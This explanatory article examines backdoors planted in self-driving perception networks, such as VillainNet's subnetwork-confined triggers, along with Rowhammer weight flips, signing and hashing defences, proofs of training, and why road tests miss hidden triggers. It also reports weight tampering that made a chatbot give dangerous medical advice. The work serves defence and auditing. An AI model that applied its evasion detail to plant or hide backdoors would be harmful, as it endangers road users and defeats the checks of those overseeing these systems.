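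These agents received their own speed and heading and lidar-based information about their surroundings, but no camera images. They are relevant here because lidar, which many hope will catch what a tampered camera network misses, can't do so if its data goes into the tampered network.

### One backdoor among many subnetworks

A car's computer may need a large, accurate network in one situation and a small, fast one in another. Training and storing many separate networks takes a lot of computation and memory. *Once-for-All* (2019) introduced a design in which small subnetworks sit inside larger ones and share their weights. The full network is called a supernet, and software can switch between its subnetworks at any moment. One supernet can contain up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks.

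Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, asked whether a backdoor could work in one chosen subnetwork and stay inactive in the others. Their example is a car that drives slowly in a storm and switches to its most accurate subnetwork. If the backdoor works only in that subnetwork, tests in sunshine won't reveal it, even if a tester happens to show the car the trigger.

Ordinary training on altered data cannot confine a backdoor to one chosen subnetwork of a supernet, because the subnetworks share weights. When the researchers poisoned a supernet this way, the backdoor worked in all 1,000 subnetworks they sampled. When they trained only the chosen subnetwork on the altered pictures, the backdoor still spread to many others.

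A backdoor can work in one subnetwork but not in another that shares its weights. Suppose a small subnetwork uses unit A, and a larger one uses units A and B. When the trigger is present, A adds 5 points to the score for "speed limit" and B subtracts 5. The backdoor then works in the small subnetwork but cancels out in the larger one. VillainNet achieves a similar result through training. It rewards the wrong answer in the chosen subnetwork and the right answer in randomly sampled others, with more emphasis on those that differ more from the chosen one.

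The researchers tested two supernet designs on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, choosing six different target subnetworks in each case. The attack success rate in the target ranged from 75.0% to 99.9%. For traffic signs, it was 75.0% to 99.3% in the smaller design and 94.7% to 99.6% in the larger one, with clean accuracy in the targets between 94.2% and 95.9%. Georgia Tech's announcement gave a figure of 99%, which is near the top of these ranges. In one CIFAR-10 run, the backdoor also succeeded 72.3% of the time in the largest subnetwork, which was not the target, although the announcement described the attack as invisible throughout the system.

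To measure how much work verification takes, the researchers made twelve tampered versions of the smaller traffic-sign supernet and sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each. They showed each subnetwork pictures with the trigger and counted it as detectable if its attack success rate was more than two standard deviations above the average for an untampered supernet. Between 4 and 67 of the 1,000 were detectable, depending on the version, so a tester who picks at random needs from about 15 to 250 tries on average to find one. The 66-fold figure is the average number of tries over the twelve versions. A few extreme cases pull it up, and the median is only about 30.

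An average number of tries is also not a guarantee. If a share $p$ of the subnetworks is detectable, the chance of finding at least one in $k$ random tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.004$, 250 tries succeed 63% of the time, and a tester who wants 95% needs about 750.

Oygenblik and colleagues already knew the trigger when they made their count. A real auditor wouldn't, and would have to run a backdoor scanner on each subnetwork, which the study did not do. Detection could take more work than the study suggests, because in the version behind the figure of 250, no sampled subnetwork responded to the trigger more than 11.1% of the time, and a scanner might well miss a backdoor that weak. It could also take less work if the car's software only ever chooses from a short list of subnetworks, since the manufacturer could scan only those.

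Checking all $10^{19}$ subnetworks is infeasible, but 66 scans would take less than three days if each took an hour. That is not much time for a company that trains driving networks, although Georgia Tech's announcement called the extra work infeasible.

The paper's experiments involved no vehicle or simulator, so press accounts of hijacked taxis go well beyond its findings. The attacker needs to know the supernet's design and the rules the car uses to select a subnetwork. The researchers list the gap between their experiments and a real attack as a limitation.

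### From a wrong output to a crash

Many of these success rates count single pictures, but a car's camera captures a sign in dozens of frames. Suppose the car's tracker uses the majority label from nine frames, and errors are independent between frames. With an untampered detector that gets 10% of frames wrong, the majority label is wrong about once in 1,100 approaches. If a trigger raises the error rate to 90%, the majority label is right only about once in 1,100 approaches. Tracking therefore removes occasional errors but confirms persistent ones, such as those caused by a trigger that stays on the sign for the whole approach.

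The attack is harder at a distance because the trigger covers fewer pixels in the image. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a mark 7.5 centimetres across is only 2.5 pixels wide at 60 metres and 5 pixels wide at 30. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. The detector may therefore have labelled the sign correctly, and the planner may already be braking, before the trigger is large enough to work. Whether the attack succeeds then depends largely on whether the tracker drops a stop sign it has already accepted when the detector labels it differently in later frames.

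A map that contains the stop sign can correct a wrong label, and lidar or radar can reveal a truck that the vision system missed, as long as a separate planner acts on that data. If every input shows a clear road, the planner has no good reason to slow down, because braking for nothing would itself be a fault.

Closed-loop tests are needed to show how much of this works in practice. In these tests, the network's output moves the car, which changes the next image, so the system can recover from an error or make it worse.

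| Study | Weights altered | Setting | How far the test followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | yes | data set, one photograph | wrong label |
| Han and colleagues | yes | data set, two vehicles | small vehicle hit trees |
| Oygenblik and colleagues | yes | data sets | wrong label |
| Shuai and colleagues | yes | recorded drives | unsafe planned path |
| Chen and colleagues | yes | MetaDrive simulator, no camera | dangerous manoeuvre |
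| Sahu and colleagues | no | CARLA simulator | collisions and traffic offences |
| Sun and colleagues | no | CARLA simulator, model car | car followed the wrong route |

The most detailed closed-loop results come from attacks on untampered networks. Sahu and colleagues attacked Transfuser and Interfuser without changing the weights their developers had released, and saw severe failures even when some frames were undisturbed. They used a simulator because covering the same range of situations with a real vehicle would have been expensive.

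*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that diverts a car to a destination the attacker chooses, without making it crash. A vehicle in front of the victim shows patterns on a rear-mounted screen and changes them according to how the victim responds. The attack succeeded in 34 of 39 attempts in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The paper points out that a car may recover from an error in a single frame, so the attacker has to keep pushing it in the same direction. The changing patterns do this, but a fixed sticker can't adjust to the victim, so the success rate doesn't carry over to a backdoor with an ordinary trigger. The result does show that constant replanning doesn't protect a car against a persistent error.

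A tampered camera network has driven a vehicle off the road, but the vehicle was small and the test gave no failure rate. None of the seven studies measured how often tracking, a map or a second sensor would have cancelled a backdoor's effect. Attack success rates from data sets are best read as the chance of a wrong output, and the chance of a crash could be much lower.

### Real cases

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone tampering with the driving weights of a car on public roads. The VillainNet researchers did not test any production system. They think compromised devices could tamper with a network that many devices train together by sending it harmful updates, but they know of no documented case of this.

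Some attacks assume a kind of access that is fairly common. Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both imagine an attacker inside a company that labels training data for others. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of nuScenes and PandaSet, two leading driving data sets, credit an outside firm, Scale AI, with labelling, and that the developers of a third, BDD100K, used Amazon's crowdworking service. These arrangements give outside labellers an opportunity to tamper with the data, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so.

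The lack of known cases probably partly reflects a lack of attempts, since there are easier ways to cause a crash. But it is weaker evidence that tampering hasn't happened than a similar record would be for cut brake lines, which a mechanic can see. A stop sign missed because of a backdoor looks like any other missed stop sign, and an investigator with no reason to suspect the weights is unlikely to examine them.

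## Comparing weights with a trusted copy

An investigator who suspects the weights can easily compare the file in the car with a trusted copy, if the manufacturer kept one. The comparison exposes even a tiny edit, as TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (2026) notes in the case of a backdoored language model. Obtaining the right trusted copy is harder, as is detecting attacks that leave the two files identical.

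### Hashes and signatures

A car can compare its weights with a trusted copy without storing that copy, by comparing the *cryptographic hashes* of the two files. A hash is a short number computed from the whole file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. Computers store the characters "0" and "1" as 00110000 and 00110001, which differ in one bit, but the SHA-256 hash of the first begins 5feceb66 and that of the second begins 6b86b273, and the remaining digits look just as unrelated. The same happens when one bit is flipped in a two-gigabyte file of weights.

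A simple checksum, such as the sum of the weights, would not be enough, because an attacker could raise one weight by 0.5 and lower another by 0.5 without changing the total. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. Trying files at random would take around $2^{256}$ attempts, or about $10^{77}$.

Someone who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash stored next to it. A *digital signature* prevents this. The manufacturer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash. The car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. An attacker who changes the weights needs a new signature and can't produce one without the secret key.

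A hash mismatch shows that the file has changed but not where. If the manufacturer hashes each layer separately and signs the list of hashes, an investigator can see which layer differs and compare only that layer with the trusted copy.

### From release to the running car

The manufacturer should make the first check at release, when it freezes and signs the weights that passed its tests. The file installed in the car often differs from the one produced by training, because software may convert the weights to a coarser format to save space and time. For example, 0.7312 might become the whole number 73 with a scale of 0.01. This changes nearly every stored number, so the hash of the training file can't be used to check the car's file, and the manufacturer has to test and sign the converted weights. If the conversion tool always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can repeat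 the conversion and confirm that nobody tampered with the weights during that step.

When an update arrives over the air, the car checks the signature before installing it. The signed package should also include a version number, so that the car can refuse any version older than the one it has. Otherwise an attacker could send an old network with a known weakness, and its genuine signature would pass.

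Each time the car's computer starts, *secure boot* repeats the check on the installed software. A small program built into the chip checks the signature on the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. Because the weights are data that a program reads, not a program themselves, the chain protects them only if one of these programs also checks the weight file.

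If the software hashes the weight file on disk and then reads it again to load the weights, an attacker with access to the computer could swap the file between the two reads. The software can avoid this by loading the weights first and then hashing the bytes in memory.

If all these checks succeed, the car has loaded exactly the weights that someone with the manufacturer's secret key signed. Those weights could still contain a backdoor, because an attacker could have planted one during training, an insider could have added one just before signing, or a thief could have signed altered weights with a stolen key.

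A mismatch can have causes other than tampering. A failed download can corrupt a file, or the investigator may have the wrong version. Since manufacturers update their networks often, the investigator needs a trusted copy of the version the car was running on the day of the crash, preferably with a hash that someone outside the company has held since that version was approved.

### Records of data and training

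If someone tampers with the weights before approval, there may be no clean copy of the finished weights. The developer can still keep records of how it made them: hashes of the training pictures and labels, the program code, the starting weights, the random numbers, and *checkpoints* (copies of the weights that the training software saves along the way). If each record includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can alter an old record without changing all the later ones. Depositing the latest hash with an outside body prevents the developer from rewriting all the records unnoticed.

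These records help most when an investigator already has a suspicion. Someone who suspects that a sticker on stop signs triggers a backdoor can search the pictures for the sticker, find out which firm labelled those pictures, and look for the checkpoint at which the backdoor first appeared. But a hash can only show whether the data has changed since the developer recorded it, so it will not reveal any tampering before then.

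An outside laboratory could also repeat the training from the records and compare the results. It will rarely get identical weights. Different random starting values or a different order of pictures lead to different networks, and even with both fixed, computers round numbers as they calculate. In the common 32-bit format,

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

because numbers that large are stored in steps of 8 and the added 1 disappears. Subtracting first and then adding gives the correct answer, 1. Graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips on which developers usually train networks, add up many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs or between types of chip. The differences start out tiny, but every training step builds on the last one, and they grow.

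Training can be repeated exactly with enough effort. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate at higher precision, round the intermediate results and record which way it rounded borderline values. Using three types of NVIDIA GPU, they reproduced the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million, down to the last bit. An exact match shows that nobody edited the weights outside the recorded procedure. If the backdoor came from the recorded data, however, repeating the training will reproduce it too.

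If repeating the training doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, the laboratory has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a careful attacker could keep changes within that limit. An edit of six weights, like the smallest in Wang and colleagues' tests, would be easy to miss among the differences between two networks trained without tampering.

### Proofs of training

Repeating an entire training run takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to verify one with less. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the trainer hand over its checkpoints and that a verifier repeat selected stretches of the training between them. They wanted to show that someone had done the work of training a network, which is easier than ruling out a backdoor. Later studies found ways to forge such records, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken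 Than You Think* (2023), which some of the original researchers co-wrote.

Spot checks are likely to miss a single edit. If the record contains 10,000 stretches and the attacker changed the weights directly during one of them, a verifier who repeats 100 stretches at random has a 1% chance of picking the right one. Choosing the stretches with the largest changes improves the odds of catching a large edit, but helps much less with a small one.

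A *zero-knowledge proof of training* avoids sampling. The trainer publishes *commitments*, which fix the data and the weights without revealing them, then proves mathematically that the stated training procedure produces those weights from that data. A company could use this to convince a regulator that it followed the procedure, without handing over its images or its network. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, faking a proof of a false statement is believed to be infeasible.

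Producing a proof of training still takes far too long for a driving network. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system tested on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on 16 pictures. One pass through the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 such steps, so proving it would take more than a month, and training usually needs many passes. Newer systems may be faster, but driving networks can have a hundred times as many weights and be trained on far more data.

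The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Cryptographers have shown for certain simple networks that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the random numbers alone, while otherwise following the training procedure. A developer could publish the commitments to its data and code, then take its random numbers from a public source such as the beacon run by NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes a new value every minute. This prevents the developer from choosing the numbers, unless it can secretly repeat the process until it gets a value it likes, so the regulator would also have to see any abandoned attempts.

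None of these methods establishes that the training pictures have the right labels. Someone still has to look at the pictures.

### Changes in memory

Weights loaded from a correct file can still change in memory during the drive. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They attacked four banks, or sections, of memory and found eight bits they could flip. When they used one of these flips to change a weight in each of five well-known image classifiers, accuracy fell by 56% to 80%.

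The flip changed the most significant exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, which multiplies a small weight by 65,536. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the network also fails on ordinary pictures. A car that checks whether its perception is plausible therefore has a good chance of noticing. OneFlip is more worrying because it barely affects accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Lin and colleagues had switched off *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra check bits along with the data. In the common design for workstation graphics cards, the memory can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block. It can detect two flips but not repair them. With three or more, it may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on bad data without warning.

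At first this seemed to be enough. With only eight flips scattered over half a gigabyte, the chance that two of them share a block is about one in a million. But Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more flips. On the most vulnerable of their four cards, an A5000, they found about 94,000 in a quarter of a gigabyte. If $n$ flips land at random among $W$ blocks, the expected numbers of blocks with two and three flips are roughly

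$$\frac{n^2}{2W} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n^3}{6W^2}$$

With $n = 94{,}000$ and $W = 16.8$ million, this gives about 260 doubles and 0.5 triples. The researchers found 306 doubles and 2 triples, so chance explains most of the result. Because the number of doubles grows with the square of the number of flips, ten times as many flips produce a hundred times as many doubles, and protection that looks complete against a weak attack can fail quickly against a stronger one.

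They then tested the A6000 with error correction switched on. Uncorrectable double flips occurred about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset. In a moving car, this would disable a vision computer, which is dangerous even though the error was detected. A program could still use the bad data for up to 10 milliseconds before the card stopped. At 20 frames a second, that is a fraction of one frame, too short to cause a lasting perception error. The researchers instead used that interval to gain full control of the host computer.

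Such control makes error correction largely irrelevant to weight tampering, because when a program writes new weights to memory in the normal way, the memory computes new check bits for them. An attack like that of Costales and colleagues, in which privileged software overwrites the weights, therefore causes no memory error.

### What this means for a car computer

Neither Rowhammer study used a car. The attackers ran their own programs on the same graphics card as the victim, which is normal in a shared data centre but requires a break-in on a car. The 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues also caused no bit flips on the newer graphics cards they tested, or on cards with two other types of memory. Cars may have yet another type. Many use LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which is also vulnerable. The 2025 study cites measurements in which LPDDR4 needed about 4,800 rapid accesses for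 the first flip, compared with 139,000 for the much older DDR3.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that the lab's researchers remotely gained full control of the driving computer in a Tesla Model S and steered the car with a gamepad. Tesla had fixed the flaws behind the remote attack in 2018, after the lab reported them.

An attacker can also reach memory through another chip in the same machine. The security firm Eclypsium changed the weights of a running language model on an NVIDIA data-centre platform, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026). The change took less than a minute, and the model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack required access to a network or management chip, with certain protections turned off. NVIDIA replied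 that strong memory access protection blocks it. A car computer also contains several processors, so its designers similarly have to consider which of them can write to the memory that holds the weights.

In July 2025, NVIDIA told customers to switch on error correction. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson, NVIDIA's range of small computers for robots and other machines, among the products covered. By August 2026, NVIDIA no longer considered error correction sufficient by itself. According to a notice from OSG (2026), a US research-computing consortium, the newer guidance is to isolate memory so that devices can't reach parts they don't need, and to monitor error counts and unexpected resets. Monitoring also has limits, because the counter of corrected errors on the cards in the 2026 study became unreliable after a few thousand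 errors, and a triple flip can occur without raising an alarm.

The most direct defence is to hash the weights in memory repeatedly while the car is driving. A network with a billion weights at 16 bits each occupies two gigabytes. If the computer can hash one gigabyte a second, a full check takes two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. That is fast enough to catch a change that an attacker made in advance, but possibly too slow to catch one timed for a particular junction. The check must read the copy of the weights that the network uses, which will be in the graphics processor's memory if the network runs there. It should also run on a separate security chip, because an attacker who controls the main computer could disable the check or restore the original weights just before each one.

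*Remote attestation* lets someone outside the car see the result. A server sends the car a fresh random number, and the security chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes it has measured. Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot replay an old report. However, a new report can still contain old hashes. Many systems measure software only at start-up, so their reports miss later changes in memory.

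The car should save the altered block before a restart erases it, so that accident investigators can examine it. A single flipped bit could be a random hardware fault, but such a fault is very unlikely to change ten neighbouring weights in every layer, as the steering attack by Costales and colleagues did.

Comparing weights with a trusted copy assumes that the hardware computes what the weights specify. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) showed that altered hardware can carry part of a backdoor, and that checks on the network alone don't detect such a backdoor.

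### Regulations and standards

Two UN vehicle regulations are relevant here, and the European Union has required all new cars to comply with both since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply them, so they don't bind robotaxi companies that operate only there. Neither mentions neural networks or weights.

UN Regulation 156, on software updates, covers weights because it defines software as "digital data and instructions". It requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates, and to keep an auditable register of the software versions relevant to a vehicle's approval. The register must include "integrity validation data", which can be hashes or simple checksums. If it contains a hash, an investigator could use it to check the weights of a crashed car against the approved version. The regulation does not require the car to check its weights while driving.

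UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess and manage the risks to each type of vehicle, including risks from suppliers. Its list of threats includes manipulation of software before an update and theft of the software provider's keys. Vehicles must also support forensic analysis of attacks. A manufacturer could reasonably treat altered training data as a supplier risk, but the regulation does not require training records or repeated training.

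Industry standards go into more detail about process. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes how to identify what needs protection in a vehicle, work out how someone might attack it and reduce the risk. By design, it doesn't prescribe technical solutions, and it sets no specific requirement for network weights. Its process covers the weights if engineers list them as something worth protecting.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals directly with AI in road vehicles. It sets out a life cycle for training data, and its scope covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components. That includes a random bit flip in a weight, but the scope does not mention deliberate tampering, which is left mainly to the cybersecurity standard.

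The most specific document on weights is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, published in 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation, a software-industry group. Under this voluntary specification, a developer hashes every file in a model, including the weights, and signs the list of hashes. The signature identifies who released the files and shows whether anyone has changed them since, but it does not certify how the developer trained the model.

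## Why driving tests miss rare failures

A valid signature shows that a car is running the weights that passed the manufacturer's tests, so its value depends on what those tests can find. Driving tests find common failures quickly but need far more driving to find rare ones, and some backdoors would go undetected however long the tests ran.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a network fails with probability $p$ on each trial, where a trial might be one approach to a stop sign or one mile of driving. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is

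$$(1-p)^n$$

A car that misses one stop sign in a hundred will pass a test of 100 stop signs 37% of the time. To find the failure rate that a clean record makes implausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. A network with a failure rate above $3/n$ would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians call $3/n$ a 95% upper bound. After 300 clean approaches, the tester can claim a failure rate of at most 1%. Claiming a rate of at most one in a million takes three million clean approaches.

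In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this calculation to road deaths. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death to show that driverless cars are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years. Other claims take even more driving:

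| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

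(The last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

### What the fleets have driven

When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, including about 50 million in the previous three months. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July. Other operators do not have to disclose their mileage, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

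Waymo's record does include a death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them, according to the news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. This death belongs in the comparison because the human death rate also includes deaths that were somebody else's fault. With one death in the record, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

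The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds.

These figures are good evidence of Waymo's average safety but weak evidence that any particular set of weights is safe. The $3/n$ bound applies only if the network stays the same throughout the test, but Waymo collected its miles over several years and many software versions. If a company with Waymo's mileage replaced the weights every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Driving that far without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in six million miles. A single deliberate crash caused by a backdoor would also not stand out in the average, because at Waymo's reported rate, 271 million miles include about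 180 crashes with an injury.

### When the trigger never appears by chance

An accidental weakness that is rare in testing will probably stay rare on the road, provided that the roads and the weather stay similar. An attacker can make a trigger common whenever they like. For a backdoor, the failure probability per trial is roughly

$$p = t \times a$$

where $t$ is the chance that the trigger is present and $a$ is the attack success rate. Take the sticker that makes a network label stop signs "speed limit", with an attack success rate of 95%. If nobody puts the sticker on a sign during testing, $t$ is zero and so is $p$. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-0)^n = 1$, whether the fleet drives a thousand miles or a trillion. Afterwards, the attacker puts the sticker on one stop sign. For cars approaching that sign, $t$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.95. The $3/n$ bound was correct, but it applied to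 roads without the sticker.

Other triggers are less well hidden because they occur naturally, though rarely, such as one model of van. If test cars meet that model once in 100,000 miles, a test of a million miles will include about ten encounters, and 271 million miles will include about 2,700. The failures will be in the records, but someone has to notice that they all involve the same model of van. If the cars meet it only once in ten million miles, a million-mile test has a 90% chance of missing it.

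A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary conditions. Suppose a backdoor activates when the road is wet, the sun is low, a bus is alongside, a cyclist is ahead and a branch covers part of the stop sign. If each condition holds on one in 20 approaches to a stop sign, independently of the others, all five coincide on one in 3.2 million. Real conditions are not independent, which can make a combination much more or much less common. A test report could list thousands of approaches under each condition without including any under all five. Chen and colleagues used a simple trigger of this kind, two overtaking cars.

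Other patterns appear only if someone places them, such as a sticker with an 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares. There are $2^{64}$ such grids, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A usable backdoor has to tolerate some dirt and blur, so suppose it also accepts grids with up to eight wrong squares. A random grid would then activate it about once in 3.6 billion tries. A tester who suspects a sticker and tries random grids is therefore very unlikely to find one that works, and stop signs in ordinary traffic don't carry random grids.

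### Making rare conditions common in a simulator

In a simulator, a tester can make rare conditions common and correct for this afterwards. This method is called *importance sampling*. If $r(x)$ is the probability of a scene $x$ on real roads and $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulator, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{r(x)}{q(x)} \cdot F(x)\right]$$

where $F(x)$ is 1 if the car fails in that scene and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over simulated scenes.

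For the five-condition backdoor, the tester could switch each condition on in half of the runs, so that all five coincide in one run in 32. Each condition is then ten times as common as on the road, so each failure is weighted by $1/10^5$. The estimated failure rate is $1/32 \times 1/10^5$, or one in 3.2 million, which is correct. A few hundred runs are enough to find a failure that would take millions of approaches to find on the road.

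That works only if all five conditions are on the tester's list. If the simulator has no buses, the backdoor stays inactive in every run. The simulated pictures must also resemble real ones closely enough to activate it.

A sticker placed by an attacker causes a further problem, because $r(x)$ is zero for any scene that contains it. Even if the simulator draws the right sticker and the car drives through the junction, the failure adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate is still correct for ordinary traffic, but it leaves out the risk from an attacker. Testers should therefore examine every failing scene, however improbable it is on real roads.

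### Searching by near misses

If the tester doesn't know which conditions to make more common, software can look for them. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm controls parts of the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the sensor readings. It earns a reward for causing a collision and loses points for unlikely events, so over many runs it learns plausible ways to make the car crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren et al., 2018) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A deep reinforcement learning algorithm found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator. The paper tested the car's decision-making, not a camera network.

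Multilevel splitting instead estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of it for language models, and an earlier study applied it to computer vision. For a car, the tester could run 1,000 tests and score each by how close the network came to missing the stop sign. The tester would then keep the worst 10%, create 1,000 variations of them, and repeat the process. If the worst 10% in the sixth round are actual failures, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs.

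Both methods use near misses to guide the search, but a backdoor may not produce any. The toy unit has a threshold of 6, so a scene that brings its weighted sum to 5 gets the same score as one that brings it to 0, and the score doesn't guide the search toward the trigger. Real backdoors often have a less sharp cutoff, and a partial response, such as the one Chen and colleagues first saw to a single overtaking car, would help guide the search. But an attacker can train the system not to respond partially, as Chen and colleagues did.

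### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

The one-in-a-billion figure for the toy unit came from a calculation that didn't require seeing the unit fire. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a US non-profit, wants to make similar calculations for whole networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim of estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training it until the estimate is acceptably low.

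Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested early methods for estimating such probabilities on three small language models. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs per case. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, usually too few for random sampling to produce the output even once.

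One method estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for an input that produces it. It records the values inside the network just before the output, splits them into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. Suppose each part is unusually high once in 1,000 runs, and the output occurs only when both are high at once. In 10,000 runs, each part will be high about ten times, but probably never both together. Multiplying the two rates still gives an estimate of one in a million.

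This method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that produces the output. Their example is a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

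A hidden trigger can also defeat the extrapolation. If the unit that carries the backdoor outputs exactly zero on every sampled input, the recorded values and the estimate are the same as they would be without the backdoor. A method that uses the weights of every layer might do better. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that such methods can match random sampling for any network, but its paper *Competing with sampling* reports progress only on much simpler cases, such as networks with random weights and trained networks with two layers.

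Even a perfect estimator depends on the choice of inputs. If the inputs are ordinary road scenes that never contain the trigger, the correct estimate of the backdoor's contribution to the failure rate is zero. Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. They note that the definition of failure must then be strict enough that the model can't meet it by accident.

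It is hard to detect a backdoor from the failure rate on stop signs, because untampered networks mislabel stop signs too. Suppose an auditor pastes a random 8-by-8 grid onto every test sign, and an untampered network mislabels one sign in 10,000. The backdoor adds about one failure per 3.6 billion signs, which raises the total by roughly three parts in a million. The auditor would need an extraordinarily precise estimate of the failure rate to detect that increase. It makes more sense to search for a grid that reliably changes the label, using trigger inversion, or to try to prove that none exists within a defined region of inputs.

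## Why adversarial examples make tampering hard to recognise

An auditor who finds a sticker pattern that reliably makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign still has to decide whether somebody planted that weakness. Untampered networks also make mistakes on inputs altered in small, specific ways, so a thorough search is likely to find such a weakness in any network. Finding one is therefore little evidence of tampering, and an auditor can mistake an attacker's trigger for an ordinary flaw.

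### Weaknesses nobody planted

The toy example of a unit that almost never fires needs only a small change to show why untampered networks make these mistakes. Keep the 10,000 random input numbers and the weight vector $w$ of length 1, but drop the threshold of 6 and let the sign of the sum decide the label: "stop" if $w \cdot x$ is positive, "speed limit" if it is negative. Now shift every input by $-2w$:

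$$w \cdot (x - 2w) = w \cdot x - 2$$

The sum follows the standard bell curve, so about 95% of the inputs labelled "stop" have a sum below 2. The shift turns all of these into "speed limit". If the weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, the shift changes each number by only 0.02. The backdoor in the earlier example needed a shift of 8 to work about as reliably, so this untampered classifier is easier to fool than the tampered one.

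The classifier adds up thousands of small contributions, and someone who knows $w$ can push them all in the same direction. Real networks combine many such sums in complicated ways, so a single shift isn't guaranteed to work this well on them, but searches do find single patterns that work on most pictures.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained networks from the internet, 40 of them image classifiers. They found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in every network. For the image classifiers, they optimised a pattern until the network gave pictures containing it a chosen wrong label, and counted the pattern only if it was no larger than a comparable planted trigger. In one standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label on 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures.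 The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%.

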